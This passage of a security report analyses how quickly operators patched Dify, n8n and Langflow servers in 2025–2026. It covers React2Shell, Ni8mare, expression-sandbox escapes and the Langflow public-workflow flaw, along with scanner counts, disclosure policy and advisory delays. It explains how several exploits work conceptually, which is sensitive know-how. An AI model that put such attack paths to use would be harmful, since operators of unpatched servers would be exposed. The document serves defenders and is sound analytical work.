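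3. Run `docker compose top web` to list the programs running in the web container. Next.js puts its version in the name of its process. A server still showing `next-server (v15.5.6)` is vulnerable, while 15.5.7 contains the fix for React2Shell.

The last check is the most reliable of the three because it does not depend on the image being labelled correctly. If the vendor has replaced an image without changing its version number, the operator has to download the image again and restart the container.

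Operators can also test their servers from outside. On 4 December, Rapid7 gave its customers a remote check that could only report a possible vulnerability, and replaced it the next day with a more conclusive version. NSFOCUS offered a tool that recognises Dify. According to The Stack's *React2Shell FUD, loathing and mass exploitation*, the security firm Assetnote released a free scanner, which Davidson called very effective at finding unpatched Next.js servers that use Server Components. Such a scanner would also detect a wrong web image if it can reach the server.

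Unlike Ray operators dealing with the ShadowRay flaw, Dify operators could clearly tell whether they had the fix, but only by checking the web container rather than the overall platform version.

### Suspicious processes

The forum thread about the ineffective upgrade begins with a security alert from a server running Dify 1.10.1. The Next.js process in the web container had opened a command line and printed a Chinese insult. A false alarm, which the alert's standard text allows for, is unlikely because a web interface has no ordinary reason to print insults. More probably, a stranger was testing whether the server would run commands. The post does not report stolen data or installed programs.

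Evidence of the attack itself is hard to find. The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted by The Stack, said that the important part of a malicious request exists only briefly in memory: "Nothing hits a log, nothing lands on disk." JPCERT/CC's analysts had the same difficulty. The web server's logs did not include the requests' content, so they had to judge the requests by details such as the address requested and the size of the response.

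Attackers' next steps are easier to see. On the Japanese server, they scheduled one program to run every hour and another to run every minute. They gave the second a name resembling "kernel", the core of the operating system. An operator can look for unfamiliar scheduled tasks, processes and outgoing connections.

The best time to check for signs of an attack is before the upgrade, because Dify's guide tells operators to run `docker compose down`, which deletes the containers along with their logs and any files an attacker left only inside them. The guide's backup step saves the data volumes but not this evidence. Deleting the web container may well remove a miner, but the operator then cannot tell whether there was one or whether to replace the stored keys.

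What an attacker could reach from the web container depended on the installation. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) notes that the container's security settings determine how an attack affects the host machine. By mid-December, Microsoft had identified several hundred compromised machines among its customers, a count that covers all software that uses React.

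### The follow-up flaws in React

Researchers who tested React's fix soon found two more kinds of flaw in the same code, which React (2025) disclosed on 11 December. One lets an attacker hang the server by sending a request that React processes forever (CVSS 7.5). The other can reveal the source code of functions on the server (CVSS 5.3). Neither allows remote code execution, and the first fix still blocks React2Shell.

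The source code leak was a small danger for Dify because anyone can already read its code on GitHub. The leak could expose passwords written directly into the code, but not those the server loads when it runs. A hanging server is a nuisance for operators whose staff or customers depend on Dify, but it is far less serious than a break-in.

The first fix for the hanging problem missed a case, which the React team found and fixed on 11 December. Dify 1.11.1 included the new fix. On 26 January 2026, the React team announced that this fix was also incomplete and that users needed React 19.2.4.

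| Dify release | Available | React version | React flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10.1 | Before the disclosure | Vulnerable | React2Shell and the later flaws |
| 1.10.1-fix.1 | By 9 December | 19.2.1 | Hanging or crashing the server; source code leak |
| 1.11.0 | 11 December | 19.2.1 | Hanging or crashing the server; source code leak |
| 1.11.1 | By 13 December | 19.2.3 | Hanging or crashing the server, in the cases fixed in January |

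React's developers said such repeat discoveries are generally a sign of a healthy response, because a serious flaw draws researchers to the surrounding code. That is a fair account of how the bugs were found, but each one requires operators to stop Dify, back up its data and restart it. n8n's operators had a similar experience in early 2026, when some of its fixes also proved incomplete.

The later Dify updates were also larger than the first. Version 1.11.1 built on 1.11.0, which had added image search and well over a hundred other changes, so anyone who wanted only the security fixes had to accept those too. The upgrade guide warned that Dify might fail to find its database after the upgrade, in which case the operator had to start it with a different command.

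Dify did not always make the urgency equally clear. Its 1.11.0 release note mentions the React2Shell fix only as a "chore" in the long list of changes, not under "Key Fixes". The 1.11.1 release note, copied on the release-tracking site NewReleases, opens by recommending that all users upgrade as soon as possible for security reasons. But Dify titled its forum announcement of the same version after the new image search and placed the "Critical Security Update" below it.

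### Other software that inherited the flaw

React2Shell affected many products at once because they shared code, unlike the AI projects in which Dong and colleagues had found the same mistakes recurring. Operators of the affected products learned about the flaw in very different ways.

The chipmaker AMD wrote to users of its Enterprise AI Suite on 4 December, one day after the disclosure. AMD's *News and Updates* (2025) says that the suite contains React Server Components and Next.js, and that "immediate action is required".

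The hosting company Hetzner emailed Jake Saunders to report signs of an attack coming from his personal server, which was by then mining the cryptocurrency Monero. In *I got hacked, my server started mining Monero this morning*, Saunders explains that operators who don't use Next.js themselves are still exposed if other software on their server uses it. Such operators may read every headline about a flaw and still see no reason to act.

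Attackers could exploit the flaw without knowing which product they had found. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (April 2026), from a group that analyses break-ins, examines a server that one attack operation had left open to the internet. The operation relied heavily on React2Shell and appeared able to scan millions of targets. Its logs indicated more than 900 successful break-ins. The attackers had collected large numbers of configuration files and credentials, including keys for AI providers, cloud services, payment platforms and databases. They were testing the credentials to see which would be most useful for further attacks.

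## January and February 2026: n8n and the count of unpatched servers

n8n released a fix for CVE-2026-21858 on 18 November 2025 but did not publish its advisory until 7 January 2026. Many n8n servers still had the flaw in December, while Dify's operators were updating React. The flaw lets an unauthenticated attacker read files on the server and, on some installations, take it over. It has a CVSS score of 10.0. Researchers at the data security company Cyera found it and named it Ni8mare. Within days of the advisory, organisations that scan the internet published counts of unpatched servers ranging from 26,512 to 105,753.

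### How form uploads let outsiders read files

An n8n workflow can start with a web form, such as one where job applicants upload their CVs. In *Ni8mare*, Attias (2026) traces the flaw to how n8n decodes the data sent through such a form. Each request includes a content type, a label that gives the data's format. If the label indicates a file upload, n8n uses code that saves the file under a random name in a temporary folder and records the location, so visitors cannot choose where it is stored. For any other label, n8n uses simpler code that accepts the data as sent.

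The form function did not check a request's label before it handled files. An attacker could label a request as ordinary data and include a fake record of an uploaded file, with a file location they had chosen. n8n then copied the file at that location, such as its own user database, into the workflow as if the attacker had uploaded it.

The attacker also needed a way to read the copied file. Attias, who works for Cyera, demonstrated one on an invented company whose staff add documents to a knowledge base through a form and query it through a chat window. Attias loaded n8n's database into the knowledge base and asked the chat for the administrator's details, then used another request to get the secret key that n8n uses to sign login cookies, the data that keep a browser signed in. With the details and the key, an attacker could forge an administrator's cookie and run commands on the server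 through a standard n8n component.

Attias therefore needed only Ni8mare to run code. On the day of the announcement, the researcher Valentin Lobstein published an attack that combined Ni8mare with CVE-2025-68613, according to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026). n8n had disclosed CVE-2025-68613 on 19 December. The flaw is in n8n's expressions, which are JavaScript that users write into workflows, for instance to put a customer's name in an email. n8n runs expressions on the server but did not isolate them well enough, so anyone allowed to edit workflows could run commands with the same rights as n8n itself. An attacker needs an account to exploit this flaw and could get one by using Ni8mare.

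### The case for and against a quiet fix

n8n acknowledged Attias's report of 9 November within a day and released the fix, version 1.121.0, eight days later. Fifty days then passed before the announcement. Attias asked about publication on 29 December, and n8n assigned the CVE number on 6 January.

n8n presented the delay as a protection for its customers. Attias suggested another reason in CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n*: the company was probably busy fixing other bugs. It did announce another critical flaw, CVE-2026-21877, on the same day as Ni8mare.

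Anyone who followed n8n's advice on monthly updates would have had the fix before Christmas, more than two weeks before attackers could read Cyera's explanation. No attacks from those fifty days are known. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-21858 (GCVE-0-2026-21858)* (2026), a copy of the CVE record last updated on 12 January, lists exploitation as "none". The cloud security company Upwind noticed more traffic aimed at its customers' n8n servers after the announcement, but its chief executive attributed this to interest from attackers and researchers, not confirmed break-ins.

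Operators could not rely on their vulnerability scanners to warn them, because the flaw had no CVE number. The security company Tenable published its check for the flaw on 8 January.

The quiet fix also left some operators vulnerable even though they responded to advisories. For CVE-2025-68613, n8n listed three fixed versions in December: 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0. Version 1.120.4 was a backport, suited to operators who wanted the smallest possible change. But it did not contain the November fix, and n8n's *Security Advisory* of January lists it among the versions vulnerable to Ni8mare. n8n already knew about both flaws when it published the December advisory, but an operator who installed 1.120.4 that day fixed only the one that required an account and remained vulnerable to Ni8mare, which required none.

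n8n has since changed its approach. In a later post on its disclosure policy, n8n explains that it now publishes the fix and the advisory on the same day and keeps the corrected code private until then. Because its source code is public, the company writes, attackers can turn the fix for a critical flaw into an exploit in "hours, not days". By that reasoning, attackers had fifty days in which to study the Ni8mare fix.

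Under the new policy, cloud customers and registered self-hosted users get at least 48 hours' notice that an update for a high or critical flaw is coming, but they don't get the update early. The notice gives them time to arrange staff and a maintenance window. Self-hosted users who haven't registered must find the advisory themselves. Regular updaters also lose the head start they had under the old policy, because everyone can now start patching only on the day the flaw becomes public. The new policy is probably still better for software with public code, since a head start helps only if attackers aren't reading the code changes.

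### How scans measure patch lag

Outsiders estimate patch lag from repeated scans, because they cannot see when an operator installs an update. Each scan shows which n8n servers respond that day and, often, which version each one reports. Together, the scans show how the share of servers on old versions shrinks. The median patch lag is the time that share takes to fall to half.

On Friday 9 January, the Shadowserver Foundation, which had also counted servers vulnerable to React2Shell, found 105,753 n8n instances vulnerable to Ni8mare. Cybersecurity Dive puts the total number of n8n instances at over 230,000, so about 46% were still vulnerable 52 days after the fix was released. Taken at face value, these figures imply a median patch lag of a little under 52 days.

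The true figure is probably longer. A server first installed in December would have started with the fix, which lowers the vulnerable share without anyone patching. Ni8mare also affects only versions from 1.65 onwards, so operators running older versions count as safe even though they are the furthest behind on updates.

The result also depends on whether patching time is counted from the release or from the announcement. An operator who updated on 9 January took 52 days by the first count and two by the second. The time from the announcement is a better measure of how quickly operators react to a warning.

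### The 44% fall in two days

By Sunday 11 January, Shadowserver's count had dropped to 59,559 instances, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue*. Of these, 28,087 were in the United States, 21,268 in Europe and 7,553 in Asia. The total was 46,194 lower than Friday's 105,753, a fall of 44%.

Some operators will have patched their servers, and others may have put theirs behind a firewall. Shadowserver may also have corrected its scan or reached fewer servers. The total number of n8n instances on the Sunday would help distinguish patching from firewalls, because firewalls reduce that total and patching doesn't, but Cybersecurity Dive gives a total only for the Friday.

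Patching probably does not explain most of the fall, because the count dropped too quickly, by about 23,000 a day over a weekend. In the 52 days before, at most 125,000 instances had moved to a fixed version or started with one, an average of 2,400 a day. Publicity and alerts from government agencies such as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security would have sped up patching, but the news broke on the Wednesday, so much of any rush should have come before the Friday count. n8n's upgrades of its own cloud instances cannot explain the drop either if the company finished them within 12 hours of the announcement, as it had promised.

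A change in the scan fits the timing better, because the flaw had been public for only two days when Shadowserver published its first count, and new checks often need correcting. This is an inference, as Shadowserver's published figures do not separate the causes.

### Why Censys found a quarter as many

Censys counted 26,512 exposed hosts running vulnerable versions. The company's release notes of 12 January include the advisory with this figure, so the count dates from the same week as Shadowserver's. It is a quarter of Shadowserver's Friday figure.

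Part of the gap arises because Shadowserver found more n8n servers than Censys did. Censys' *December 22 Advisory* (2025) reports 103,476 n8n instances of any version, and Shadowserver's total was about 2.2 times as large. Shadowserver also classed a larger share as vulnerable, 46% against roughly 26% for Censys. Together these differences account for the fourfold gap (2.2 × 1.8 ≈ 4), although the Censys total is a few weeks older than its count of vulnerable hosts.

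The two organisations also count different things. Shadowserver counts unique IP addresses in its n8n statistics, and one server can respond at several. The Censys search covers hosts and websites running n8n versions below 1.121.0, so it misses any server whose version Censys could not read. The search has no lower version limit, so it includes servers running versions older than 1.65, which Ni8mare does not affect.

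*The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026) reports a third total of more than 70,000 n8n instances, found on 8 January through Shodan, the search engine Oligo had used to count Ray servers. The three totals range from 70,000 to 230,000, so a percentage from one scanner should not be applied to another's total. None of them covers n8n servers on private networks, which an intruder already inside the network could attack.

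The press sometimes dropped these distinctions. The December figure of 103,476 included every n8n instance Censys could find, even patched ones, and Censys called them "potentially vulnerable". eSecurity Planet's headline, *103K n8n Automation Instances at Risk From RCE Flaw*, omits "potentially". Attias estimated that Ni8mare affected 100,000 servers but did not explain how Cyera arrived at that figure, which CyberScoop repeated.

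Even an accurate version count can overstate the danger. Tenable's *N8n < 1.121.0 Remote Code Execution (Ni8mare)* (2026) notes that the company's check relies on the version number and does not test for the flaw. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL*, a guide to its scans, similarly cautions that its version-based checks may flag servers whose operators have taken other protective measures or don't use the affected feature. An operator who blocked public access to all forms, as TechRadar suggested for those unable to upgrade, could still appear in the count.

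### What the February figure refers to

The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that more than 24,700 unpatched n8n instances had been online in early February. That figure concerns CVE-2025-68613, the flaw in n8n's expressions, while January's 105,753 concerns Ni8mare, so the 77% difference is not a measure of patching over those four weeks. SC Media gives the Shadowserver count for 5 February as 24,607 and mentions it alongside the Censys figure of more than 100,000 from December. Both concern CVE-2025-68613, but the Censys figure includes patched servers.

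The February count sets a rough upper limit for Ni8mare, because every version with Ni8mare except 1.120.4 also has CVE-2025-68613. If Shadowserver's scans for the two flaws covered the same servers, then at most about 24,600 servers, plus those on 1.120.4, were still vulnerable to Ni8mare by 5 February. Leaving 1.120.4 aside, the count would have fallen by at least 35,000 in 25 days, or about 1,400 a day. The drop of 23,000 a day over the January weekend therefore stands out from the weeks after it as well as the weeks before.

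Operators do not seem to have taken n8n servers off the internet in large numbers. Intel 471's *CVE-2025-68613* (2026) reports 71,537 servers on Shodan on 16 March, close to King's total from January. The searches may have differed, though, and new servers could have replaced old ones.

| Date | Count | What it includes | Scanner | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December | 103,476 | All n8n instances | Censys | Censys |
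| 8 January | Over 70,000 | All n8n instances | Shodan | King |
| 9 January | 105,753 | Vulnerable to Ni8mare | Shadowserver | Cybersecurity Dive (rounded) |
| By 12 January | 26,512 | Versions below 1.121.0 | Censys | Censys |
| 11 January | 59,559 | Vulnerable to Ni8mare | Shadowserver | TechRadar |
| 5 February | 24,607 | Vulnerable to CVE-2025-68613 | Shadowserver | SC Media |
| 16 March | 71,537 | All n8n instances | Shodan | Intel 471 |

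### How many servers could attackers actually enter?

King works for Horizon3.ai, a company that tests whether its customers' systems can be broken into. The company examined data from customers' n8n installations and found none that an attacker could exploit through Ni8mare, even among those running vulnerable versions.

King explains this by noting that an attack requires both a form on the server that anyone can open without signing in and a way to retrieve the copied file. A standard installation provides no way to retrieve it. Of the 70,000 instances on Shodan, only 76 showed n8n's chat component, the kind of tool Attias had used. King concludes that operators with limited time need not make this update their top priority.

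The figure of 76 is weak evidence. A chat window can be on a page that Shodan never visited, and files can also be retrieved without chat. For example, n8n's notice describes a form whose final page gives the visitor a file to download.

The customer result is stronger, but King does not say how many n8n instances it covers. If none of *n* randomly chosen servers is exploitable, the true share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be 10% with 30 servers, or about 6,000 of the 59,559 that Shadowserver counted on 11 January, and 1% with 300 servers, or about 600. Horizon3.ai's customers are also not a random sample, because they pay for security tests and are likely to run their servers more carefully than someone who set up n8n for a demonstration and forgot about it. King's finding is a good reason to think that far fewer servers were exploitable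 than the version counts imply, but it cannot be used to estimate how many were exploitable across the internet.

n8n supplied a workflow that operators could use to search their installations for vulnerable forms. The company later found that forms without an upload field were also vulnerable, and it corrected both the workflow and its notice. The first version may have missed some vulnerable forms, so operators who had run it and found none needed to run the corrected version unless they had installed the update.

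King's advice also considers only Ni8mare, but a single upgrade can fix several flaws. Operators who postponed the upgrade in January because Ni8mare was hard to exploit may also have left CVE-2025-68613 unpatched shortly before attackers began using it.

### The incomplete fix for CVE-2025-68613

In mid-January, the internet company Akamai saw a botnet called Zerobot exploiting CVE-2025-68613, about four weeks after the flaw's disclosure. Zerobot was previously known for attacking internet-connected devices. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 11 March and gave federal agencies until 25 March to patch. It was the first n8n flaw in the catalogue.

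Intel 471, which monitors criminal forums, considers the need for an account a minor obstacle. Some servers let anyone register, and attackers can guess passwords, reuse stolen ones or get in through Ni8mare. Metasploit, a widely used hacking toolkit, also included an attack module for the flaw, so attackers did not have to write their own.

By then, n8n's December fix had turned out to be incomplete. On 6 February, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned of CVE-2026-25049, another flaw that allowed remote code execution. *N8n Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-25049)*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, describes it as an escape from n8n's expressions, the feature involved in the earlier flaw. The new flaw affected versions before 1.123.17 and 2.5.2, including all three that n8n had listed as fixed in December. AhnLab's advisory lists 1.123.17 as both affected and fixed.

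In March, Pillar Security disclosed CVE-2026-27577, another way to escape the expression system, with a severity score of 9.4. Expressions are hard to secure because n8n has to let users run useful JavaScript while keeping that code away from the rest of the server. If the developers block one route, an attacker can look for another. n8n has said it is working on design changes that would remove whole classes of these flaws.

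The company also argues that a growing number of advisories shows closer scrutiny, not worse code, and points out that Linux and PostgreSQL have long lists of published flaws too. This is a reasonable account of the total, but it does less to explain three critical flaws in one feature within three months. In the meantime, the version that operators needed kept changing:

| Announced | Flaw | Fixed in |
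|---|---|---|
| 19 December | CVE-2025-68613 | 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0 |
| 26 December | CVE-2025-68668 and CVE-2025-68697 | 2.0.0 |
| 7 January | CVE-2026-21858 (Ni8mare) | 1.121.0 |
| 7 January | CVE-2026-21877 | 1.121.3 |
| By 6 February | CVE-2026-25049 | 1.123.17 and 2.5.2 |

n8n's January notice told operators to install 1.121.0 or later. That was correct for Ni8mare, but version 1.121.0 still had the four other flaws known at the time. Geordie AI (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, told readers on 5 February that version 2.2.2, the one recommended in January, was no longer safe. It counted eight new vulnerabilities since then.

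### Why operators delay

Cyera's *What Ni8mare Teaches Security Leaders About ShadowAI and Modern Risk* (2026) warns that the flaw also concerns companies that never knowingly adopted n8n. An employee can start a server and connect it to company accounts without telling the security team, so nobody puts it on the list of systems to update. Even a known server may have no owner, like the demonstration servers that Jim Sherlock of ProCircular described, or its owner may have changed jobs.

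Other servers stay on an old version because their operators have pinned it, which means writing its exact number into the Docker configuration. Restarting the server then doesn't change the version unexpectedly; it stays the same until somebody edits the file. Pinning protects against faulty releases and against malicious ones, which LiteLLM's users encountered in March 2026. But it also means that somebody has to notice each security fix and update the version number.

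Reversing a failed update can be difficult. A new version may change the database's structure when it first starts, which is called a migration, and the old version may then be unable to read the data. The operator then has to restore a backup made before the update and loses whatever the workflows saved after that backup. Updating to a new major version is riskier because developers often change how existing functions behave. Rapid7 lists 2.0.0 as the first version without two of the December flaws, so operators on the 1.x line had to move to a new major version to fix them.

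Operators also fear broken workflows, but documented failures from the Ni8mare update are scarce. In the forum thread under n8n's notice, one user reported that AI agent steps had begun to time out "since this update (we think)" and asked whether this was a known problem. Nobody in the thread confirmed the cause. One uncertain report is weak evidence of how often updates fail, but an operator reading the thread before upgrading would find the question unanswered.

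Large organisations face further delays. Some customers told n8n that 48 hours' notice was too short because they have to get changes approved, try them on a test copy and wait for a maintenance window. If the window is monthly, a fix released the day after it has to wait about a month. n8n recommends agreeing on a faster procedure for security fixes in advance and automating updates so that they need at most one person's approval. It also advises operators to let only trusted users edit workflows. That would have limited who could exploit the flaws in expressions, but it would not have stopped Ni8mare, which attackers could exploit without an account.

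## March to May 2026: attacks within hours of an advisory

On 17 March 2026, an entry appeared in GitHub's advisory database for CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that let strangers run code on Langflow servers. Twenty hours later, someone was using it on decoy servers run by the cloud security company Sysdig. Langflow had no stable release that fixed the flaw until four weeks after the entry appeared. n8n, by contrast, had given its users seven weeks to install the Ni8mare fix before explaining that flaw.

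### How public workflows let visitors run code

Langflow users can make a workflow public, for instance to offer a chatbot on a website. Anyone with the link can then run it without an account. When they do, Langflow should load the saved workflow from its database and build it. But the endpoint (the web address that receives the request) also accepted an optional, complete workflow definition. If a visitor sent one, Langflow built it instead of the saved workflow.

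A workflow definition includes the Python code of its components. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the advisory, traces the attacker's code through ten steps to Python's exec function. The same function ran strangers' code in the 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-3248. Langflow ran some of this code while building the workflow, so the attacker did not have to start the workflow.

Langflow had fixed the 2025 flaw by requiring a login. That fix would not work here, because public workflows are meant for people without accounts. The advisory recommends removing the optional field, so that visitors can run only what the owner saved.

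An attacker needed a server with at least one public workflow and that workflow's identifier, which is part of the shared link. If automatic login was on, the attacker could meet both requirements by creating a public workflow as administrator. According to the advisory, automatic login was on by default.

### The first 25 hours

Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys at several cloud providers. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives the times of the main events:

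| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March, 20:05 | The advisory appears in GitHub's database | |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First request that uses the flaw | 19 h 59 min |
| 18 March, 16:39 | Sustained scanning of several decoys begins | 20 h 34 min |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker copies a decoy's environment variables | 24 h 50 min |

Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and Langflow operators often keep API keys and database passwords in them. The attacker also searched the decoy for databases and configuration files, and read the files that held secrets.

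The earliest requests came from four IP addresses within 35 minutes and contained the same code. They appear to come from nuclei, an open-source scanner that tests servers with templates, each written for one flaw. The official collection had no template for this flaw, so somebody had probably written one within a day. Sysdig thinks a single person used the four addresses. Two other addresses used custom scripts and sent the data they collected to the same server, which suggests one attacker or a shared set of tools. The six addresses Sysdig recorded in 48 hours may therefore represent only two attackers.

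The time of the first attack cannot be determined from the decoys, because they started running after the advisory appeared and recorded only attacks on themselves. The report's full title refers to attackers who "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours", but Sysdig describes no real victim. Sysdig also infers a "massive attack surface" from Langflow's 145,000 GitHub stars, but stars count bookmarks rather than servers, and Censys had found 7,000 exposed instances.

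### Scans, attempts and break-ins

A scan looks for servers that run a certain program or version. An exploitation attempt is a request that uses the flaw, and it may fail. In a successful intrusion, the attacker's code runs and the attacker uses the access. Sysdig's decoys recorded activity that became more clearly hostile over about five hours.

The requests at hour 20 ran a command that shows which user account the server is using, then sent the result to an outside address. This proves that a server is vulnerable but takes nothing of value. Between hours 21 and 24, an attacker listed files, read the server's list of user accounts and tried to install a second program from a machine prepared in advance. The environment variables were stolen after that.

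Michael Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, told SC Media he was confident that security researchers had not caused the activity, mainly because those responsible downloaded further programs. The downloads are good evidence that the attackers with custom scripts were not researchers. They are weaker evidence about the four scanning addresses, because a researcher counting vulnerable servers might send the same harmless command. The safest conclusion is that somebody was testing the flaw on strangers' servers by hour 20 and that somebody was using it to steal by hour 25. An operator who checks for updates once a week would usually be too late to prevent either.

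Sysdig published its findings on 19 March, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 25 March.

### How an advisory becomes an attack

The advisory contained a working proof of concept, so attackers did not have to start from a description. The copy at OSV, last changed 11 minutes after publication, includes complete commands and the results of successful tests. Sysdig nevertheless reports that no public proof of concept existed when the attacks began and that attackers built their exploits from the advisory's description. Its narrower claim, that nobody had published a separate exploit repository on GitHub, may well be correct.

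The scanner's requests seem to have followed the example, since both begin by creating a new public workflow on the server. Creating a workflow requires an account or automatic login, so these requests would have worked mainly on servers that had left automatic login on.

The 20 hours therefore show how soon attackers used a ready-made example, and are a poor measure of how long it takes to work out an attack from a written description.

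An attacker could probably have written an exploit even without the example. The advisory gives the endpoint's address, the name of the dangerous field, and the files and line numbers the code passes through. Someone who knows Python would only need to write a valid workflow definition and put a command in it.

Attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw from the corrected code alone, by comparing it with the old version to see what the developers removed or restricted. The recommended repair for this flaw removes one field from one function. A reader of that change would learn that the field was dangerous and could follow it through the old code to see where its contents went. GCVE's copy of the GitHub record, *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026), shows that by 26 March the record linked to a change in Langflow's public code. Attackers could study the change while ordinary users had no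 stable release that included the fix.

Studying an old flaw can also help people find a new one. The advisory compares CVE-2026-33017 with the 2025 flaw point by point, and both end in the same function. Anyone who had studied the earlier flaw had good reason to look for other routes to that function, much as Dong and colleagues searched AI projects for variants of known vulnerabilities.

Publishing a working example lets defenders check whether a fix works, and in this case it exposed a serious mistake.

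### The release that did not contain the fix

GitHub's database initially listed Langflow 1.8.1 as the last vulnerable version, which implied that 1.8.2 was safe. The release notes for 1.8.2 mentioned a fix for the flaw, and NVD also treated 1.8.2 as the only version that was not vulnerable. On 25 March, users asked Langflow for a Docker image of 1.8.2 so they could upgrade, and Langflow soon published one.

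Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the software security company JFrog, reported the next day in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable. They had looked through the changes in 1.8.2 and could not find the fix. They then successfully ran the public proof of concept against both the Python package and the Docker image. Langflow's maintainers confirmed that the fix belonged to version 1.9.0, which they had not yet released, and quickly had GitHub's record corrected.

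Langflow's own advisory had named the right version, but misleadingly. The CVE description, which NVD (2026) received on 20 March, states that the issue "has been fixed in version 1.9.0", but Langflow (2026) did not announce that version until 13 April, 24 days later. Penligent, a security vendor, gives its PyPI release date as 14 April. The one-day difference may be due to time zones, or Langflow may have announced the version before uploading it to PyPI.

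Two more releases, 1.8.3 and 1.8.4, came out in between. Their change lists, copied in NewReleases' *github langflow-ai/langflow 1.8.3* and *github langflow-ai/langflow 1.8.4*, are identical. Each contains one change to Langflow's automated tests, three to its documentation, and no mention of a security fix. A change list alone is weak evidence, because the notes for 1.8.2 listed a fix that the release did not contain. But the CVE description also counts every version before 1.9.0 as vulnerable.

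| Date | Newest stable version | Could an operator install the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 1.8.1 or 1.8.2 | No |
| 25 March | 1.8.2 | No, although the release notes listed it |
| 26 March | 1.8.2 | Only in a nightly build |
| 8 April | A 1.8 release | Only in a nightly build |
| 13 or 14 April | 1.9.0 | Yes |

A nightly build is an automatic snapshot of code still in development. Engelberg and Ouzan found that the build 1.9.0.dev18 blocked the attack, and they recommended replacing Langflow with the nightly version. This was the only fix that operators could install without changing the code themselves, but an unfinished version may contain new faults and may change the database in ways that make it hard to go back. Operators also needed to check the build number, because NVD lists 12 earlier builds of 1.9.0, up to dev11, as vulnerable.

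The corrected records left another gap. From 26 March, GitHub's entry gave 1.8.2 as the last affected version, and NVD's version list also ended there. A scanner that applied this limit literally would have marked 1.8.3 and 1.8.4 as safe. GitLab's database counts every version before 1.9.0 as affected, according to Penligent, so two tools could have given opposite results for the same server.

### A deadline before the fix

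CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks from the listing, until 8 April, to deal with the flaw, compared with three weeks for the Langflow flaw of 2025. The first stable release containing the fix arrived five or six days after the deadline.

Agencies could still comply, because CISA had instructed them to apply the vendor's mitigations or, if none were available, to stop using the product. But an agency that treated this as routine patching could have installed 1.8.2, recorded the task as complete and remained open to attack.

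Other authorities also told operators to install a version that had not yet been released. On 23 March, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026) had "Patch Immediately!" in its title and listed versions before 1.9.0 as vulnerable. It mentioned mitigations as an alternative, but not that 1.9.0 was still unreleased.

Within a week, on 24 March, Langflow published an advisory for another critical flaw, which let people with an account run code through its AI assistant. CERT-Renater, the response team of the French academic network, passed the advisory on three days later in its *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN338* (2026). The note lists versions up to 1.8.1 as affected and 1.9.0 as patched, but does not say whether 1.8.2 is affected.

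The first recorded attack came 26 days before the release of 1.9.0, the first stable version with the fix, so even an operator who installed every stable version on the day it came out would have been exposed for 26 days. Sysdig presents the attacks as a sign that operators patch too slowly, which explains only part of the danger. It puts the median time to deploy a patch at about 20 days. An operator who took that long to install 1.9.0 would have been exposed for about 46 days, more than half of them before a stable fix was available.

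Langflow could have avoided most of this by waiting to publish the advisory until it released the fix, as n8n now does. Keeping the flaw secret until April would also have been risky, because others might have found it. But an advisory with a working example and no stable fix gave more immediate help to attackers than to operators.

### What operators could do before 1.9.0

Operators who did not want a nightly build could still protect their servers. Sysdig recommended blocking access to the vulnerable endpoint or disabling public workflows if no patched version was available. Either step would have stopped public chatbots and demonstrations from working. Operators whose staff were the only users of Langflow could instead put the server behind a firewall or a separate program that requires a login.

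Turning off automatic login helped but was not enough on a server with a public workflow, because an attacker could take the identifier from the shared link. A server with automatic login off and no public workflows did not meet the conditions in the advisory.

Operators who could program could also have patched Langflow themselves, because the advisory describes the repair in enough detail to remove the dangerous field from a local copy. Those who used the ready-made Docker image would have had to build their own image and remember to replace it when 1.9.0 came out.

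Sysdig also argues for software that monitors programs as they run, which it sells. Such a tool can raise an alarm when Langflow suddenly starts a command line or contacts an address that attackers often use, even if nobody has yet described the flaw. This is a reasonable argument for using one until a fix is available. But the alarm comes after the attacker's code has started, and copying the environment variables takes a single command. A tool that only alerts a person would have been too slow to stop the 20-second theft on VulnCheck's decoy, though the operator would have known to replace the keys.

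OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) describes another critical flaw in the public workflows feature that affected every version before 1.9.2, including 1.9.0.

### From a project's notice to an automatic alert

Dependabot can't warn the projects that use Langflow until GitHub's staff have reviewed Langflow's notice and matched it to a software package and a range of versions.

Segal, Segal and colleagues measured how long the review takes in *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026). They collected 35,774 reviewed advisories on 23 September 2026, mainly to study fixes that programmers made with help from AI coding agents. Advisories linked to such fixes waited 21.95 days on average, and others from the same months waited 19.45 days. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

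These averages run from the day a flaw becomes public, in the project's own notice or in NVD, to the day GitHub finishes its review. They do not include the time developers need to write a fix or operators need to install it.

The averages also conceal a rapid change during the year. For advisories that began as a project's own notice on GitHub, the median wait was:

| Month in 2026 | Median wait for GitHub's review |
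|---|---|
| January | 0.4 days |
| May | 5.7 days |
| July | 29.3 days |
| September | 41.4 days |

The months must refer to when an advisory reached the central database, because an advisory first published in September could not have waited 41 days by September 23. The figures exclude advisories that GitHub had not yet reviewed, so they don't show how long those would wait.

The likely cause is the volume of advisories. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories from 2026 by late September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. GitHub reported 1,560 in May alone, more than five times its usual monthly output. Its reviewers handled them roughly in order of arrival, often in batches. GitHub's documentation gives a maximum of 72 hours for the process, but by May the typical wait was almost twice that.

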